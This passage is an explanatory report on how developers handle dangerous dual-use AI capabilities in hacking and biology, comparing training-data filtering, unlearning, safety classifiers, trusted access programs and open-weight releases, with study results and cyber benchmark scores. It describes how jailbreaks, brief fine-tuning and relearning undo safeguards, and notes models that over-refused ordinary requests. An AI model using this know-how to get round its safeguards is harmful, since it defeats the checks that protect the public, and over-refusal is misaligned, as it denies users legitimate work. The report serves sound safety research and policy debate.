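# Removing Dangerous AI Capabilities or Keeping Them Behind Restricted Access

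## What is the choice between removing a dangerous capability and restricting access to it?

Some abilities of AI models, such as finding flaws in software or troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, help with both protective and harmful work. These are called dual-use capabilities. A developer has two broad options for handling them: removal, which covers any attempt to make the model lack the capability, and restricted access, which keeps the capability in the model but lets only approved users reach it. Restricting access keeps the capability available when, for example, a hospital's network is attacked. Developers have tried both, often together. The choice became pressing in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic withheld its strongest model from the public, largely because the model was skilled at breaking into computer systems.

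### Where a capability sits

A language model is a large network of simple processing units. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the next, and they contain everything the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without going through its developer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers set a model's weights in stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples from across the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge of what the examples contained.

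Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A developer might, for instance, continue training a general model on medical scans. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and the developer rewards some and penalizes others. The reward can be based on human ratings or an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

Both of these later stages work on weights that already hold what the model learned in pretraining, which is one reason removal is hard. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them, and a little more training on a relevant task brings hidden abilities back.

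The product people use consists of a model and the software around it, including filters on inputs and outputs. Developers can change that software without changing the model's weights.

### Two examples of dual use

In a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held for AI systems, one entry found 77% of the flaws that the organizers had planted in real software, along with others that were there by accident. Maintainers can use such a list to repair the software and intruders can use it to break in, and a request to look for flaws looks much the same from either. Some related tasks are more likely to serve an attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model the company withheld in April, says that building computer worms is very rarely innocent, writing exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in) sometimes is, and looking for vulnerabilities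 frequently is.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, which means working out why a laboratory procedure has failed. This help would be useful both to a vaccine researcher and to someone trying to grow a pathogen as a weapon. How much it raises the danger is uncertain, because an attacker must still obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures. Several developers nevertheless added safeguards to new models in 2025, after they tested the models and could not rule out that they would help novices.

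Hacking skill is probably the harder of the two to separate from ordinary work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page attributes Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity directly to its general skill with code, since a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find the weak points in it. According to Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests its models for dangerous abilities, the hacking skill emerged from general improvements in code and reasoning, and the model was not explicitly trained to hack.

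### The range of options

Developers can act at any point from collecting the training data to signing up customers.

The earliest removal method is data filtering, which leaves chosen material out of the training data so that the model never learns the capability. Restoring the capability then requires teaching it to the model. O'Brien and colleagues filtered text on dual-use biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such text. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a search tool could provide some of what the filter had kept out.

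Unlearning changes a finished model so that it loses specific knowledge or skills. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) review the research in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organization Concordia AI, and find that unlearning has tended to obscure hazardous knowledge without removing it. They cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods. Relearning is the return of a removed capability through further training, and tamper resistance is the amount of such training that a removal withstands. At Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that removing a dangerous capability entirely would be ideal but had "remained elusive technically", and that it might damage beneficial uses too much for anyone to adopt it.

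With localization, the developer steers the chosen knowledge into a known part of the weights during training so that it can be deleted later. Deleting that part should remove the capability, and the developer can keep the complete version for other uses. The developer can restore the capability by putting the part back, while an outsider with the trimmed model would have to teach it the missing material. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have so far shown this only at small scale.

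Every option except removal leaves the capability in the weights. A developer can use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach the model to refuse harmful requests, but a jailbreak (a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards) can still bring out the capability. A universal jailbreak works for a whole class of requests. People who can retrain the model have an easier route, since a small number of harmful training examples can undo the refusals.

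A safety classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. Instead of refusing a blocked request, the developer may send it to a less capable model, called a fallback. Outsiders who want the dangerous capability need a jailbreak that works against both the classifier and the model. The developer can restore the capability for a chosen customer by turning the classifier off, without retraining the model.

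That switch makes a trusted access program possible. In such a program, the developer vets users and loosens safeguards for those it approves, so they can use the capability. Anyone else would have to deceive the vetters, get hold of an approved account or steal the weights.

Finally, the developer can choose not to release the model outside the company. The model keeps the capability, and staff may continue to use it on the company's own computers. Outsiders can get the model only if the company later decides to release it or someone steals it, although a rival can still build one with the same capability.

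A developer can combine these options. Shah and colleagues treat refusal training, removal, monitoring and vetted access as layers of one defense, and add security against theft of the weights. Every option that keeps the capability depends on that security, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the classifier or the vetting.

### What changes when the weights are public

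Classifiers and vetting work only while the developer runs the model. Users reach a closed model through an app or a programming interface, and the developer keeps the weights. Anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model. There are levels of access between these two, and developers can lose some control even without releasing the weights. Some let customers fine-tune a closed model through the interface, and Tse and colleagues point out that this can override its guardrails.

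Once the weights are public, the developer cannot see what people ask the model, so it cannot notice a pattern of abuse or close an account. It also can no longer block requests. A classifier that ships with the weights helps against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, but anyone who holds the weights can trivially disable it. A developer can release a closed model later, but it cannot undo a release. Hosting sites can take the model down, which deters casual users, but copies on private machines remain.

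Most people lack the computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune the largest models, which gives some protection. But a single capable group can strip the safeguards and publish the modified model for others to download. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to assess an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could make it do after retraining, and to treat it as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

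An open-weight developer can realistically either keep a dangerous capability out of the weights or keep the weights private for longer. Z.AI chose to delay publishing the weights of its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then access broadened, and the company published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. A staged release like this gives a developer time to find and fix problems, but the developer can no longer restrict access once people have downloaded the weights.

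Open weights also let defenders run and adapt a model on their own machines without anyone's permission, an advantage that no trusted access program matches. This matters to organizations that cannot send their data to an outside company. Open models also limit what a closed developer can achieve by restricting access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent tests. If the same gap holds for a dangerous skill, restricting access to it in a closed model gives defenders a head start of months.

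### The decision of April 2026

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour internal review, the company's first of this kind for any model. In testing, the model found zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, and turned many of them into working exploits with little human steering. It was also the first leading model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that testers estimated would take an expert more than ten hours.

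Anthropic acknowledged limits to the evidence. The simulated networks had no active defenders. The model failed a separate exercise that imitated industrial control systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a sealed-off computer for testing). The results supported the narrower conclusion that the model could attack at least small, weakly protected company networks from start to finish without help.

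On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. Instead, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access...*, it gave access to a group of large technology and security firms and to roughly 40 more organizations that build or maintain critical software. It named the scheme Project Glasswing. Anthropic's risk rules, its Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the decision. The company did not try to remove the capability from the model. It monitored the partners' use but blocked nothing, so that defenders had the whole capability.

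The obvious alternative was a public release behind a classifier, but Anthropic did not think it could yet build a good enough one. The company wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for general access. A cybersecurity safeguard has to stop attackers without blocking defenders, who ask for much the same things. Anthropic planned to try new safeguards first on a less capable model. The blogger Simon Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, found the risks credible and thought it reasonable to restrict access to give defenders more time.

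Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that on 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to the public with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology. At the same time, it released Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to those who already had access to Mythos Preview.

### Four tests

Arrangements this different need common measures, and four questions cover most of what is at stake.

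- How complete is the removal or the block? A model may fail an examination on viruses and still reason well from a paper that someone pastes into the prompt. A classifier may stop a request in one wording and miss it in another.
- How easily can someone undo it? For a removal, the measure is tamper resistance: how many training steps, how much data and what expense it takes before the capability returns. For a block, it is the effort that a jailbreak costs, and whether the jailbreak is universal.
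- How fast do approved users get the capability? Time to access is the time between asking for a restricted capability and being able to use it. If the developer has removed the capability and kept no intact copy, defenders must wait for someone to train it again. Under restricted access the wait depends on the vetting, and the numbers are large: Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced cyber capabilities.
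- What does legitimate work lose? A filter can strip out useful science along with the dangerous part, and a classifier can turn away a hospital's security team. The experts behind the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warn that overly aggressive safeguards on cybersecurity requests can hamper defenders, while attackers can move to capable open-weight models beyond anyone's oversight.

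## How well does leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data work?

To filter training data, a developer has to find a small amount of unwanted text among hundreds of millions of documents without throwing out much ordinary science. Several developers say they do this for safety, but O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that none had described how. Their study, *Deep Ignorance*, is probably the most detailed public account. It came from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

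### How the filter works

The team wanted models that lack "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but closely related to what someone would need for a biological weapon. They used a language model to extract specialist terms from 15,231 of the papers that biosecurity experts had already picked out as covering such facts. They then removed terms that were too common in general biology, which left a blocklist of 6,178 terms.

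A program checks every training document against this list. Documents with fewer than two listed terms, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training set. On a labelled test set that included ordinary web pages, this check caught 98% of the documents it should have caught, but more than half of those it flagged were false positives. Flagged documents therefore go to a second stage, a small language model that the team trained on about 198,000 labelled examples to tell biothreat papers from other text. The model scores each document in pieces, and the filter drops the document if any piece scores above a threshold.

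O'Brien and colleagues compared two versions of the filter. The strong filter skipped the second stage and dropped every document with two or more blocklist terms. It removed 8.42% of documents in the main stretch of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stretch on higher-quality text. The weak filter treated the main stretch the same way but used the second stage in the final one, where it removed 4.96%. Running both stages over all the data added only 0.83% to the computing needed for training, because looking up words takes almost no computing and the second stage only processes documents the blocklist flags.

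### What the filtered models no longer knew

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, using 550 billion tokens for each. They then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions on dual-use biology, where guessing scores 25%.

A model could answer many of the test's questions without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, and three other language models all answered the same 405 questions correctly when given only the answer options. The team removed those questions and also made a harder version, which never shows the model the options together and instead measures the probability it assigns to each one.

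| | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat questions, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biothreat questions, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did little or no better than guessing. When the options were shown, they still scored about ten points above guessing, which may reflect leftover knowledge or test-taking tricks. Filtering hardly changed their general ability. But the filter might also have removed quiz-like documents, so the models might merely have lost practice at multiple choice. To test this, the team trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 extra multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points, so the gap between them remained.

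These are modest models, though. The unfiltered one scored only 18 points above guessing on the cleaned-up questions, so there wasn't much knowledge to remove. Filtering also had a partial effect in a test at Anthropic. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random-guessing baseline, while useful abilities survived.

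### How much further training the filtered models withstood

The main argument for filtering is tamper resistance. For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This safeguard, added after training, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful examples. On ordinary tests, it suppressed biothreat knowledge about as well as filtering did.

Filtering held up better than circuit breaking under further training. Earlier safeguards like circuit breaking had consistently failed within several hundred training steps, often far fewer. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of training on biothreat-related papers, more than ten times as many as the comparison safeguards. Training on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. This matters for open-weight models because companies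 routinely fine-tune them on their own documents and could remove a safeguard by accident.

As the team acknowledged, 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter would cost under $100 in rented computing for someone who already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the main obstacle. The WMDP question sets and paper collections cost more than $200,000 to build, even though they cover fairly harmless material. Collecting hazardous text would presumably take rarer expertise. Data is a plausible obstacle for laboratory know-how scattered across many papers, but nobody has measured how good a collection would have to be to reverse the filter.

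### Dangerous information in the prompt

A filtered model lacks certain facts, but it can still use them if they appear in its prompt. To test this, researchers wrote 1,000 biothreat questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that this gives an attacker limited help, because anyone who can find the right passage could read it themselves. That is fair for the questions they used, which they designed so that a non-expert could answer them from the abstract. The argument is less convincing for tasks where the model contributes the reasoning, such as comparing dozens of papers or working out why a procedure failed, and their test does not cover those tasks.

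Adding circuit breaking to filtered models partly closed this gap. The models then mostly failed the biothreat questions even when the prompt contained the answer. The combination also held up better against prompts with many worked examples and against direct manipulation of the model's internal signals, and it did about as well as either method alone on the other tests. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage containing the answer.

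The team also tried, without success, to obscure any remaining knowledge by adding to the training data biothreat papers that a language model had rewritten with false information. This slowed relearning slightly on one test and often raised scores on the others. The team suspects that the fake papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

Filtering also seems to work better on some targets than others. O'Brien and colleagues tested smaller models that another group had trained without toxic and harmful text. These models were only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than their unfiltered counterparts, and they were easier to corrupt with prompts full of examples. The researchers' explanation is that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, while a model can pick up a hostile tone or a willingness to comply from almost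 anywhere in the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Filtering out whole documents discards harmless text and still leaves some dangerous text in. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because the models they could train were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. About 77% of the documents in their training data contained some medical tokens, but their document classifier flagged only 18% as medical. Only half the tokens in the flagged documents were medical.

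Researchers trained a small classifier to label medical tokens using the words on both sides of each token, since a word like "virus" can be a medical term or a computing term. They then tested two ways of handling the medical tokens. In the first, the model saw them as context but was not trained to predict them. In the second, a blank placeholder replaced them, so the model never saw them.

They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and compared how well each predicted medical text. For the filtered models, they calculated how much computing an unfiltered model would have needed to do equally well. The largest model trained with blanked-out tokens predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both gaps grew with model size because the unfiltered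 models got better at medicine faster than the filtered ones.

On two medical licensing and entrance exams, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance. A judge model rated the token-filtered models' answers to ordinary health questions about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's. Performance dropped slightly in biology and not at all in other sciences or the humanities.

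A model that knows no medicine can still learn to refuse medical questions, but how well it does so depends on how the medical text was filtered out. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with medical tokens blanked out refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable rise in other refusals. The model trained with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easy. Consistent with this explanation, it was poor at telling one branch of medicine from another.

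Document filtering did less well against relearning in their tests than in O'Brien and colleagues'. They compared both kinds of filtering with RMU, a widely used unlearning method. At 1.8 billion weights, the model with blanked-out tokens needed 13 times as much medical text as the RMU model to catch up with an unfiltered model, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) ran a similar medical test at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, on models of up to about 1 billion weights. At the largest size, the document-filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens of medical papers and the token-filtered one after 230,000. The researchers then added active suppression, adjusting the weights at regular intervals during training to make the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. With suppression, catching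 up took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with document filtering alone, and general ability suffered little. But that is only about 0.01% of the model's original training data. When tested on medical questions instead of text prediction, the suppressed model had no advantage over the token-filtered one by the end of a longer attack.

### Viruses left out of biological models

Some AI models learn from genetic sequences instead of text. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and the chipmaker NVIDIA developed one called Evo 2. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained it on 9 trillion base pairs, the letters of DNA (*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, 2026). It can predict the effect of a mutation or write new sequences. ESM3 does similar work with proteins, and its open version is called ESM3-open. Developers usually release such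 models with open weights, and filtering the training data has become their standard precaution.

A table from NVIDIA shows that the developers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms with cell nuclei) out of the training data and kept bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The omission had the intended effect. The commentary *The time window before biological AI spreads* says it made the model worse at modeling human viruses and at making predictions about them. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* reports that Evo 2 produced only random DNA when users asked for sequences of the excluded viruses. The developers of ESM3-open excluded a large set of viral proteins, which made its predictions about mutations in viral proteins substantially worse and barely affected its other predictions.

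Evo 2 also remained useful without the excluded data. The Arc Institute's *Evo 2: One Year Later* describes how the developers used the model to design a working bacteriophage, a possible route to treating infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

The weak point of this method is that its effects may not last. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that excluded knowledge sometimes came back quickly, such as between species of the same genus, and that the filtered model may already contain some of the unwanted signal. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities. Nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with, so it is hard to say how much of the loss the fine-tuning reversed.

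Maiwald and colleagues got around this in October 2026 by training both kinds of model themselves. The team, largely from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, used the design of ESM-2, an earlier protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights, and trained each model on about 315 billion tokens. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the entries), and the widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8%). They tested how well the models could fill in hidden parts of a protein, predict the effects of mutations and tell which distant parts of a protein touch.

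The filters mainly affected predictions about viral proteins, and they affected larger models more. Growing the model from 8 million to 3 billion weights raised its score for predicting viral mutations by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with laboratory measurements. On non-viral proteins, both versions gained 0.23. In the smaller models, filtering made no clear difference to mutation prediction.

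Most of the losses were on retroviruses (the family that includes HIV), where the unfiltered model had also done best. The filter had little effect on mutation prediction for several other families, so an average over all viruses is a poor guide to the effect on any particular one. Widening the filter also had diminishing returns. In models with 650 million weights, removing 42 times as many entries increased the damage to viral prediction by a factor of only 1.6.

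Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance at every model size. The 3-billion-weight model cost the most to fine-tune, at $47 to $79 for 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip. Data would not be the bottleneck here, because most of the relevant protein sequences are already public. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the Oxford research organisation GovAI, similarly says that for biological models in general, filtering slows or deters misuse but does not block it.

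A protein model trained without data on one viral family mostly failed to learn about that family from the others, so restricting access to newly collected data on dangerous viruses could work where filtering public data does not. However, Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and they measured how well the models predicted proteins, which is not the same as the ability to make a dangerous virus.

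### Does filtering get stronger as models grow?

For both text and proteins, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models got larger. This is encouraging, but the largest models in these scaling experiments are very small by the standards of current products. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A capable enough model might learn a subject from the few examples that get past the filter, or from a handful that a search tool puts in its prompt.

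The studies seem to disagree about how model size affects relearning. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less further training to catch up, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. Part of the difference comes from how they measured the further training. Rathi and Radford expressed it as a share of the original training, and they gave larger models more original training. Glarou and Jaggi did the same. Between their smallest and largest models, the number of tokens needed to undo token filtering rose by roughly 40%, but the share fell because the original training grew about ninefold. For document filtering, the number of tokens itself fell slightly. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of original training, so the number and the share rose together.

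Whether an attacker can afford to undo a filter depends on the absolute cost. A larger model needs more computing per token, so the dollar cost probably rises with model size, but how much it rises at the scale of a leading model is a guess.

It is also unclear how well the method works on other material. *Deep Ignorance* used mostly English web data and a subject with a distinctive vocabulary. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists filtering across many languages, images and sound as an unsolved problem, along with whether a model can assemble a dangerous ability from pieces of training data that each look harmless. It also singles out subjects where harmful and useful skills are closely linked, with hacking as the main example.

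### Getting the knowledge back

If a vaccine laboratory needs virology that was filtered out of a model's training data, the easiest remedy is to put the information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a closed model could connect trusted users to a database of dual-use knowledge and deny access to everyone else. A filtered model's ability to use information in its prompt, which weakens the protection when the model is open, would then be useful. This approach requires no change to the weights, but it supplies only what someone thought to put in the database, and it may not replace the fluency that comes from training on a subject.

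A developer can also train the missing material back in. Rathi and Radford propose offering a filtered model to the public and a full one to vetted users, and they expect that making the second from the first would take fairly little extra training. Their evidence is indirect. They varied when filtering began and found that starting it 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. They infer that most of the benefit comes early and that a developer could add the material back later without starting over. The protein study tested adding material back more directly. In its model with 650 million weights, restoring the viral knowledge worsened performance on non-viral proteins by less than a tenth as much as it improved performance on viral ones.

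Training a second, unfiltered model from scratch is an expensive way to have both versions. One of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about five days to train on 128 high-end chips, and a leading model takes far more computing power. A developer who wants both versions would do better to plan for them before training starts.

The further training that restores the removed knowledge for a vaccine laboratory also restores it for an attacker who has the model's weights. A filter that the developer can easily reverse is therefore easy for others to reverse too, unless the developer has something they lack. For text, that could be the removed documents, already found and sorted. O'Brien and colleagues did not release theirs, out of caution. The developer has no such advantage for viral protein sequences that anyone can download.

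## Can hacking skill be left out of a model that programs well?

A model that has never read about a particular virus cannot easily work out the missing facts, because somebody had to discover them in a laboratory. But when a user asks a model to check a program, the prompt contains the code, including any flaw in it. Suppose a program copies a customer's name into a space with room for 20 letters and never checks the length. A longer name will spill into neighbouring memory. A programmer looking for the cause of a crash and an intruder both have to notice this, and both can do so by reading the code carefully.

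Hacking is therefore closer to a skill than to a body of knowledge. Data filtering gave less protection in biology when the user pasted the missing facts into the prompt, and users normally supply the information this way when they work on software. A model that was bad at spotting flaws would probably also be bad at debugging, which few programmers would accept. Like Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute sees attack skills as a by-product of general progress, according to gentic.news.

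Turning a flaw into a working exploit takes specialist techniques as well as careful reading, because operating systems and browsers have protections that make most flaws hard to use. Leaving attack material out of training would therefore probably hurt a model's exploit-writing more than its flaw-finding. Several models released in 2026 allow a rough check of this.

### Opus 4.7 and 4.8

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, a week after it announced Project Glasswing. According to ITPro, the company said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training, which means lowering them without lowering other abilities. Quartz (2026) reported that the model improved on Opus 4.6 in areas including software engineering.

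In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the model's system card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged Opus 4.7's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, although its general capabilities had improved. The deliberate attempt to reduce cyber ability may have worked, roughly cancelling out the general gains, or it may have had no effect and the upgrade happened to add little that was useful for hacking.

Opus 4.7 scored well behind the strongest models of the time in outside tests. The UK AI Security Institute uses capture-the-flag tasks, in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 succeeded 48.6% of the time on the hardest of these, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The gap was smaller on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws. SoftwareReviews' *GPT-5.5-Cyber* gives scores of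 73.1% for Opus 4.7 and 83% for Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview was more capable overall, so it would probably have led on these tests even without the experiment. Isolating the experiment's effect would require a copy of Opus 4.7 trained without it, and no such copy is public.

In tests Anthropic ran with the safeguards off, the next model, Opus 4.8, did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tasks, so whatever had held Opus 4.7 back did not keep its successor at the same level. Opus 4.8 was still substantially behind Mythos Preview.

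### Opus 5 on finding and exploiting flaws

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. The company did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks, and attributes whatever hacking skill it has to general improvement. Anthropic ran five tests with the safeguards off and compared the results with those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.

The test most relevant to discovering flaws is named after OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for them in open-source software by feeding programs huge numbers of malformed inputs until something crashes. Anthropic chose about 830 starting points in 228 software projects. The model receives the program and the place where input enters it, with no clue about where a flaw might be. It scores 0.2 for causing a crash that involves misuse of memory, and more as it gains control over what the program does, up to 1.0 for taking over the order in which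 the program carries out its instructions. Any score above zero therefore means the model found a flaw, and a score of 1.0 means it also built a complete exploit.

In the Firefox 147 test, the model starts with crashes that an earlier Claude model had found in that version of the browser. It has to identify which of them an attacker could use, then build an exploit that reads a secret file. Anthropic ran 250 trials, five for each of 50 kinds of crash. The test leaves out the browser's sandbox and some of its other defences, so a successful exploit would not by itself compromise a real user's computer.

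Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets the flawed version and the patch that repairs it, which shows where the flaw is. The test divides the path from a first crash to full control into 16 steps and records how many the model completes. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, tests planning. The model has to carry out a multi-stage attack on a simulated network with monitoring and simulated employees, and recover when something goes wrong.

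| | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147, at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147, complete exploits in 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

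On OSS-Fuzz, Opus 5 found flaws about as often as Mythos 5 but built fewer than a third as many complete exploits. Anthropic sees the same pattern in the Firefox results, but they are weak evidence that Opus 5 is nearly as good at finding vulnerabilities, because that test gives the model the crashes at the outset. A partial success there shows that the model took the first steps of an exploit. The case for near-equal discovery therefore rests mainly on OSS-Fuzz. Even there, both models stop at about 80% and may have found nearly everything within reach, so the test might not measure any lead Mythos 5 has on harder flaws.

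The size of the exploitation gap also varies a good deal. On ExploitBench, Opus 5 produced three quarters as many complete exploits as Mythos 5. The fifth test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can write working exploits for 869 known flaws. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 with a two-hour limit on each attempt, but Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Opus 5* that it fell behind with a six-hour limit. Opus 5 seems to make less use of extra time than Mythos 5 does.

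The UK AI Security Institute tested an earlier version of Opus 5 on simulated company networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 of attacking small, weakly secured company networks once it has a foothold inside. Opus 5 completed one attack from start to finish in 8 of 10 attempts, which is comparable to Mythos 5's result. No model has completed the attack on a second network, which has antivirus software and other basic protections. Opus 5 once reached step 22 of 23 there, one step further than Mythos 5 ever had, but on average it got less far than Mythos 5.

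These networks have weaknesses common in real networks, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker can probably get past most of them without the kind of exploit needed to break into Firefox or Chrome. If so, a model that is poor at writing new exploits could still do serious damage to an organization that is behind on its updates. However, these networks had no staff responding to the attacks, and neither did the ones Anthropic reported on in April.

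### Did the omission cause the gap?

SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic presented Opus 5's weaker exploit-writing as a deliberate result of not training it on offensive tasks. This explanation is plausible because Opus 5 equals or beats Mythos 5 on many tests of programming, reasoning and office work. A shortfall concentrated in exploit-writing suggests some difference in how the two models were trained.

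Anthropic says Mythos Preview had no explicit training in hacking either. If that is also true of Mythos 5, leaving hacking tasks out of Opus 5's training cannot explain the difference between the two models. The difference may instead come from the ability to stay on course through long, frustrating work, which would be consistent with the ExploitGym results. Comparing Opus 5 with a version trained on hacking tasks would settle the question, but Anthropic has not released one.

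The comparison with Opus 4.8 is easier to interpret. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, complete Firefox exploits rose from 22 to 131 and complete ExploitBench exploits from 2 to 99, though Anthropic was not aiming for this increase. Leaving hacking tasks out of training may have made Opus 5 worse at writing exploits than it could have been, but the skill still grew several times over in one generation.

The remaining gap closed within two months. On 1 September, Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.1 as the strongest cyber model it had released, substantially ahead of Opus 5 on almost all its tests. Three weeks later it followed with Opus 5.5, which it found to match or exceed both earlier models on every cyber test it reported. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models available to vetted security teams.

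When Anthropic summarized the Opus 5.5 results, it gave no reason for the change and did not say whether it had again avoided training on hacking. If it had trained the model on hacking, the results can't be used to judge whether leaving the skill out works. If it had not, general progress was enough for Opus 5.5 to overtake the best hacking model of three weeks earlier. Either way, Anthropic was now relying on the classifiers around the model to contain the skill, and it temporarily set them to block more than usual as a margin against jailbreaks.

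### Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with and without the material

In October 2026, Moonshot, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, published the comparison that is missing for the Claude models. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training. The model became better at finding and exploiting flaws as that training increased, and Moonshot looked for the cause.

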